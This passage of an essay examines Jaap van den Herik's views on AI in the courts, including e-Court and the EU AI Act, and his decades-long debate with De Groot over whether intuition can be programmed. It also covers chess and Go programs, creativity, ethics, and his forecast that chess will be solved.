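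A British case shows how this can happen with very simple software. Courts in the United Kingdom used an electronic form to calculate what divorcing couples could afford in maintenance proceedings. The retired Dutch judge Reiling recounts in *Courts and Artificial Intelligence* that a small mistake in the form added debts to a person's assets instead of subtracting them. The form produced wrong figures in 3,638 cases over two periods between 2011 and 2015 before anyone corrected it. A person could have checked each calculation by hand. Maintenance was Van den Herik's own example of an area where judges already follow the computer.

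The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, adopted principles for AI in the courts in December 2018. One principle is that users must stay in control. Reiling takes this to mean that a judge must understand what the system does and be able to depart from its result easily. The British judges were presumably free to depart from the form, but this freedom was of little use as long as they did not suspect the form was wrong.

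### e-Court

By then, the Dutch public had already experienced a largely automated court called e-Court, a private online arbitration service founded around 2010 by Henriëtte Nakad-Weststrate and others. Creditors, mainly health insurers, used it to collect unpaid bills. The insurer filed its claim online, and the customer had a month to choose an ordinary court instead. If the customer did nothing, the case went ahead, and software did much of the work on the award. The insurer then needed a state court's permission to enforce the award.

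These cases were technically easy, since most customers did not dispute the bill. The opposition was about fairness, and it peaked early in 2018. Debt advisers and journalists reported that many people did not understand the letters or realise that they could go to an ordinary court. Critics also asked who the arbitrators were, how independent they could be of the companies that brought the cases, and how closely the state courts checked the awards. Insurers stopped sending cases, and the courts delayed enforcement.

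Nakad-Weststrate was meanwhile writing a dissertation on e-Court at Utrecht. In his farewell lecture, van den Herik recalled a fierce dispute in the law faculty there over whether anyone could take a doctorate on the concept at all. He proposed moving the project to Leiden, with himself and Gerard Meijer, a professor in Rotterdam, as supervisors. He had hoped that Leiden, whose motto calls the university a bulwark of liberty, would spare them a similar dispute, but people pressed their advice on the dean, Joanne van der Leun, who thanked them and said that she would decide for herself. Van den Herik's last advice to Nakad-Weststrate was to take "eCourt" out of the title. She defended the thesis on 17 October 2018 as *De Notaris en Private Rechtspraak* (The Notary and Private Adjudication).

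In his view the argument had moved from academic and technological questions to a social one, whether we want this or not. That is partly true, but it makes the opposition sound like a matter of taste, when much of the criticism was about things e-Court could have changed, such as unclear letters and a lack of openness about its arbitrators. People who do not realise that a case is under way cannot tell anyone about their circumstances, so the human measure is already missing before the software is used.

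Another of his doctoral students, Daniel Dimov, had a similar but less dramatic experience. Dimov designed a procedure for settling online disputes with a crowd of volunteers, and made fairness its central requirement. Van den Herik thought the design was technically excellent and lacked only public acceptance. He and Dimov asked about eBay, which had been using a procedure of this kind, and heard that it had stopped developing the idea for various reasons.

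He seems to have accepted that the public may reject AI in law. In the 2022 podcast he said that if it does not fit our society, people should ban it, "no hard feelings". He asked only that they not hide behind opaque reasoning when they do.

### What the law allows now

The European Union has set conditions for using computers as judges, but has not banned it. Its AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. This includes similar systems used in arbitration and other alternatives to the courts, so a new e-Court could also count as high-risk. Software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, does not. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee and override it. These duties were due to apply from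 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

No article of the Act explicitly forbids a machine judge. According to its preamble, however, AI may support judges but not replace them, and a human must still make the final decision. A preamble guides the interpretation of a law but creates no separate prohibition, so a member state that wanted to appoint a computer as a judge would have an argument, though a weak one. The state would also have to respect the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights.

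The Dutch judiciary has shown no sign of wanting to replace judges with computers. In 2017 Frits Bakker, then chairman of its national council, suggested automating decisions in routine cases so that judges would have more time for the others. In a 2018 letter to parliament, published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government warned that courts would lose effectiveness and legitimacy if they fell behind while the rest of society adopted AI. The courts have since done less than Bakker suggested. In 2025 the district court in Rotterdam began testing a language model in criminal cases. Once the judges have decided on a sentence, the model helps write the part of the judgment that explains it.

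## What does he expect of machine intelligence beyond the courtroom?

In 2021 Van den Herik told Rijcken that computers might be able to handle creativity, intuition and ethics by the end of the century. The usual view was that computers analyse data and only people handle those three. He had been arguing about intuition since 1978, mainly with Adriaan de Groot, one of his thesis supervisors.

### De Groot's argument

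At their first meeting about the project, Van den Herik said that his research would eventually lead to a program stronger than the world champion. De Groot replied that he would be pleased to supervise the research but that the prediction was wrong. As Van den Herik recounted in his 2016 Tilburg address, De Groot reasoned that intuition is a vital part of chess and that grandmasters play so well because they have it. Since nobody can program intuition, De Groot concluded, computers will never play at grandmaster level.

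The argument works only if "vital" means that no player, human or machine, can reach that level without intuition, but De Groot's evidence was about people. A person has time to consider only a few moves and needs some sense of which ones deserve attention. Belle was already examining 160,000 positions a second in 1980, so it needed that sense much less.

Van den Herik did not make this objection at the meeting, saying only that he did not know how it would happen but believed new technology would solve the problem. At Van den Herik's defence in 1983, the rector allowed ten extra minutes so that De Groot, who had come from the island of Schiermonnikoog, could oppose his own student. The rector then declared a draw. Within days De Groot wrote an article for the weekly *Intermediair* about "the blind spot of Van den Herik", a phrase that Van den Herik borrowed 38 years later for the title of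 his Leiden farewell address.

They debated again in Leiden in 1987, when Van den Herik showed the audience what ChipTest, a forerunner of Deep Blue, could do. The chairman put the vote at 50–50 both before and after the hour-long discussion. Van den Herik saw people change sides in both directions and suspects De Groot was slightly ahead.

Deep Blue's win in 1997 showed that De Groot's conclusion was false, so at least one of his premises was false too. Van den Herik saw two possibilities. Perhaps chess does not need intuition, since a program without it had beaten the champion. Or perhaps intuition is knowledge that people do not recognise as such, and it was already implicit in the chess knowledge that the programmers had put into Deep Blue. De Groot responded that month with a newspaper article whose title translates as "Intuition is indispensable for chess players". Van den Herik thought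 De Groot should have reconsidered his position, but the title is compatible with the result if it refers only to human players.

Deep Blue could have won under either possibility, so the match does not show which is correct. There is some evidence that human knowledge mattered. Grandmasters had helped to train the program, and according to van den Herik it used a pattern-recognition technique that Dap Hartmann had developed after seeing the opening library of a Delft chess program. But it also searched far more positions than any person could. To separate the effects of knowledge and search, someone would have had to remove the chess knowledge and measure how much weaker the program became. Even then, people could have disagreed about whether the removed knowledge was intuition.

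### What the word means

De Groot defined intuition as judging or deciding "in a manner that cannot be made explicit". Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer who had worked with Turing during the war, defined it differently. He told Van den Herik in an April 1981 interview that intuition was "rule-based behaviour where the rules are not accessible for consciousness".

English speakers say "a big red car" and not "a red big car", and most of them cannot explain why. By Michie's definition, this is intuition. They follow a rule without being aware of it, but a linguist can discover the rule by studying what they say, and a programmer can then code it. De Groot's argument that nobody can program intuition because the chess player cannot explain it assumes that the player's explanation is the only way to find out how the player decides.

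In 1979 Ross Quinlan published, in a book that Michie edited, a method for deriving rules from large collections of examples. Chess researchers welcomed the method because they hoped to use it to extract understandable rules from endgame databases.

Michie's definition has its own weakness because it assumes there are rules to find. A grandmaster's judgment may rest on thousands of remembered patterns that no short rule can summarise. If the whole collection counts as a rule, then almost everything a brain does is rule-based, and it is trivial to say that intuition is too. Van den Herik admitted that he felt he could do something with the definition but had no idea how to give it a meaning. He and De Groot agreed that intuition is neither irrational nor infallible, but disagreed on whether anyone could program it.

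### The 2016 claim

In his Tilburg address, *Intuition is programmable*, Van den Herik proposed recording people's intuitive behaviour and decisions, extracting the considerations hidden in the data, and having a programmer turn them into building blocks for future AI programs. He compared this to finding the genes that cause a disease.

He drew some of his support from art. Igor Berezhnoy, one of his doctoral students, had studied how a computer can recognise a painter's work. Van den Herik names the brushstroke, the composition and the combination of colours as the key features. He argued that a program with enough stored features could compose a new Van Gogh. Perhaps only experienced experts would notice that it was not genuine, because it would lack the small mistakes Van Gogh made against his own style. David Cope's programs had already composed music in the styles of Bach and Mozart.

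He gave most space to the work of Ruud Mattheij, who was finishing a dissertation at Tilburg. The work was part of a project with Eindhoven on persuasive agents, which are on-screen characters that try to get people to do something, such as use less water at home. Such a character has to notice how the person reacts. Mattheij used a Kinect, a Microsoft device that uses infrared light to measure the distance to each point in a scene. An existing method found body parts by comparing single pixels in these depth images. Mattheij compared whole regions instead, and Van den Herik reports that three experiments showed the strength of this approach.

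No public database contained properly labelled depth images of people making spontaneous gestures, so Mattheij built one. He also studied how people and on-screen characters imitate each other. Small changes in what people saw and heard led to significant changes in their facial expressions and detectable changes in their voices. He concluded that people can have a social relationship with a humanlike character.

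This is useful research, but it gives the claim little support. Mattheij asked how far a computer can detect body parts and behaviour from depth information. A camera that detects a frown has recorded a reaction, but someone still has to show that the reasons behind a decision can be inferred from it. Van den Herik conceded part of this, saying that recognising intuitive expressions is different from creating them and that Mattheij's successors would have to apply deep learning to intuition.

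The mismatch is clearer in *Computers and Intuition*, the shorter version of the address in the journal of the International Computer Games Association. There van den Herik limits his conclusion, which he calls "provisional, but undeniable in my opinion", to mental intuition, the kind people use to solve problems. Posture and facial expressions are not evidence about that kind of intuition. De Wildt's model of "suitable work" would have been a more relevant example, since it at least tried to reproduce decisions.

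### Better evidence from Go

Much stronger evidence came from the board game Go less than two months after the address. The search methods that worked in chess had failed in Go, mainly because nobody could write a good formula for evaluating a position. In 2004 the French researcher Bruno Bouzy published a way around this, in which the program plays random games to the end and checks who won. Rémi Coulom developed the idea further, and in 2008 Guillaume Chaslot, Van den Herik and three colleagues published a formal description of the resulting method, Monte Carlo tree search. The program follows the most promising line found so far, adds a new position, plays a simulated game from there, and uses the result to update its estimate of every position along the way. It repeats these steps many times to identify the good moves.

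DeepMind combined this search with neural networks in its program AlphaGo. It trained the networks partly on the recorded games of strong players, so that they learned to predict such players' moves. This is close to what Van den Herik had proposed, because the program learned from decisions that the players could not fully explain. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a many-time world champion, 4–1. Commentators took its 37th move in the second game for a beginner's mistake until Lee, after long thought, discovered how strong it was.

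DeepMind then trained AlphaZero without human games. In 2017 the program learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so its evaluation of each position had to be much better.

Nobody can fully state how AlphaZero judges a position, which comes close to De Groot's definition of intuition. De Groot was therefore wrong that such judgment is beyond a computer. But Van den Herik was wrong about how a computer would acquire it. In 1983 he expected AI to make unconscious knowledge explicit, and in 2016 he still expected a programmer to write that knowledge into the program. AlphaZero's programmers instead wrote a procedure for learning, and the program stores what it learned as millions of numbers that are about as hard to interpret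 as a grandmaster's intuition.

### From imitation to results

Van den Herik first defined AI by human thinking and later by adequate results, which shows why he could lose interest in how a program works. Until about 2000 he wanted programs to stay within what Michie called the human window, meaning people could understand them and carry out their steps. Deep Blue was far outside it. The arrival of machine learning also made him want to separate artificial from natural intelligence, according to Leiden University's *Interview with Jaap van den Herik by BNVKI* (2022).

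The current definition fits modern AI much better, but it is very broad. Even a thermostat could count as AI, because it deals adequately with a cold room. Whether a system qualifies depends on what counts as adequate, and he gives no general standard for that. The definition also makes his dispute with De Groot less important, because a program that decides well enough is AI whether or not it has intuition. He nevertheless kept defending the claim that AI can have intuition. A trade magazine on working conditions published an interview with him under a headline that translates as "Intuition can be captured in AI" (Arbo's *Intuïtie is wél in AI te vangen* (2024)).

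### Creativity, ethics and general intelligence

He told Rijcken that creativity will never be a problem for computer scientists. He cited Michie's view that it is one of the least valuable human abilities, because genetic algorithms or even random search can imitate it so well. A genetic algorithm starts with many random solutions, keeps the best ones, and combines and slightly alters them to produce the next generation. Van den Herik and three colleagues used this technique to tune how a chess program evaluates positions, and won an international award for it in 2014.

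Producing new things is easier than recognising which of them are good, however, and creativity requires both. A chess program can keep the versions that win games, but a poem has no such score. Even a perfect new painting in Van Gogh's style would depend on a style that he had to invent. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom Van den Herik quotes in the Tilburg address, thought that people without a special intuition for mathematical order could learn mathematics but not create it.

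By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they produced pictures, music and stories on request. Van den Herik was right about creativity, but his date of the end of the century was far too cautious. Mathematics resembles chess in that a computer can check whether a proof is correct, while people still have to judge whether a story is good.

He considers ethics the real difficulty. He told Rijcken that it depends on culture and has more than 170 definitions. He thinks there is no objective right or wrong, only different approaches to ethical reasoning. He also believes that researchers can formalize every local and global legal system, with conditions that express the human measure. His only suggestion for research was to search for such conditions.

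Moral disagreement within a country may be harder for a computer to handle than differences between cultures. If researchers could formalise each country's law, a computer could apply Dutch rules in the Netherlands and Indian rules in India, but Dutch people who disagree about euthanasia all live under the same law. If there is no objective right or wrong, nobody can show that a machine has given the correct moral answer, only that its answer fits the views of a particular group. Language models can now apply different moral views to a case and explain each of them, sooner than Van den Herik expected, but someone still has to choose which view the machine should act on.

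Van den Herik took no firm position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rijcken described as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a person performs. Rijcken asked him about a 2020 paper by the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, who argues that AGI will not be realised because computers do not live in the world and so cannot acquire the unspoken knowledge that people gain by doing so. Van den Herik had rejected a similar argument by De Groot for forty years, but he answered that Fjelland's paper contained many truths and might be right. He said he could not foresee what AGI would bring. He still expected AI judges, so he evidently did not think they would require AGI.

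He was bolder about language models, a year before ChatGPT appeared. He thought the descendants of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, had a great future, and he expected BERT itself to open a new era in computer games. Like BERT, ChatGPT uses a type of neural network called a transformer. General-purpose models of this type now write software, prove theorems and discuss legal cases. They have learned from text much of the unspoken knowledge that Fjelland thought computers could not acquire. In 2024 researchers at DeepMind trained a transformer to play fast chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

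### Will computers solve chess by 2035?

Van den Herik expects computers to solve chess around 2035, that is, to prove whether perfect play by both sides leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In 2018 he called this the one research challenge left in computer chess. A program that beats every existing opponent has not solved chess, because a perfect opponent might still beat it.

Computers solve chess endgames by working backwards from checkmate, and the same method would solve the whole game if a computer could list every position. Researchers have completed such lists for all endings with up to seven pieces, roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ positions, but the whole game has more than 10⁴⁴.

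Jonathan Schaeffer's group used a shortcut to prove in 2007 that checkers is a draw. To show that a player can at least draw, a proof needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves and can ignore the player's other options. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the proof took about 10¹⁴ calculations. If the same ratio on a logarithmic scale held for chess, a proof would take about 10³⁰ calculations. A million computers, each doing a hundred million calculations a second, would need about 300 million years.

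This is a rough estimate, and somebody may find a much better shortcut. But faster computers alone will not make the forecast come true by 2035, and Van den Herik did not tell Rijcken what else would. His 1983 forecast was much safer, because a program only had to play better than a person.

### Risks and oversight

He discussed the oversight of technology in a talk to a pension research network (van den Herik, 2017, slides for *Big Data, Deep Learning en Innovation*). His main example was a bank that sold a ten-euro psychological test to unemployed people who wanted to start a business. A student who took the test received a 30-page report through a link ending in 45420, and wondered what would happen with 45419 or the 3,000 numbers before that. The bank had taken no security measures, and panic followed at the bank and the university.

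Van den Herik drew five lasting concerns from this: ethics, privacy, security, safety and integrity. He distinguished security (protection against deliberate damage) from safety (protection against accidents). For each concern he named a way to monitor it, such as an ethics committee, a "privacy barometer" or software that detects intruders. He expected national data authorities and national ethics committees to provide oversight, and said that the tension between depending on technology and trusting it remained a challenge.

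The example illustrates privacy problems well, but the fault was in an ordinary website, and a competent programmer could have prevented it. It is less helpful for a system whose makers cannot fully explain its decisions. The slides also leave open what powers the national bodies would have, particularly whether they could stop a company from using a system.

His later remarks are more favourable to machines. He gave an invited lecture, "History and Future of AI", at the European AI conference in Kraków. *Expanded BioGraphy* dates the lecture to 2022, but the conference took place in 2023. In *From Karlsruhe to Kraków*, a tribute to the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels for that conference, van den Herik (2023) hoped for new services in which ChatGPT might have a voice "on equal footing with our voice". He acknowledged that most AI researchers would rather remain in charge. An equal voice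 need not mean equal power, since people can listen to a colleague and still overrule him, and van den Herik did not say whether he meant both.

In 2024 he and his doctoral student Georgios Stathis published their ideas on ethical and preventive legal technology, including a discussion of the EU's AI Act. These ideas grew out of Stathis's work on "intelligent contracts", which they had also presented to judges in India. That year he told Arbo that the problem was public support, not the technology. But the two are hard to separate, because people have good reason not to support a system whose mistakes nobody can explain. None of these statements addresses catastrophic risk from AI or the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, known as alignment.
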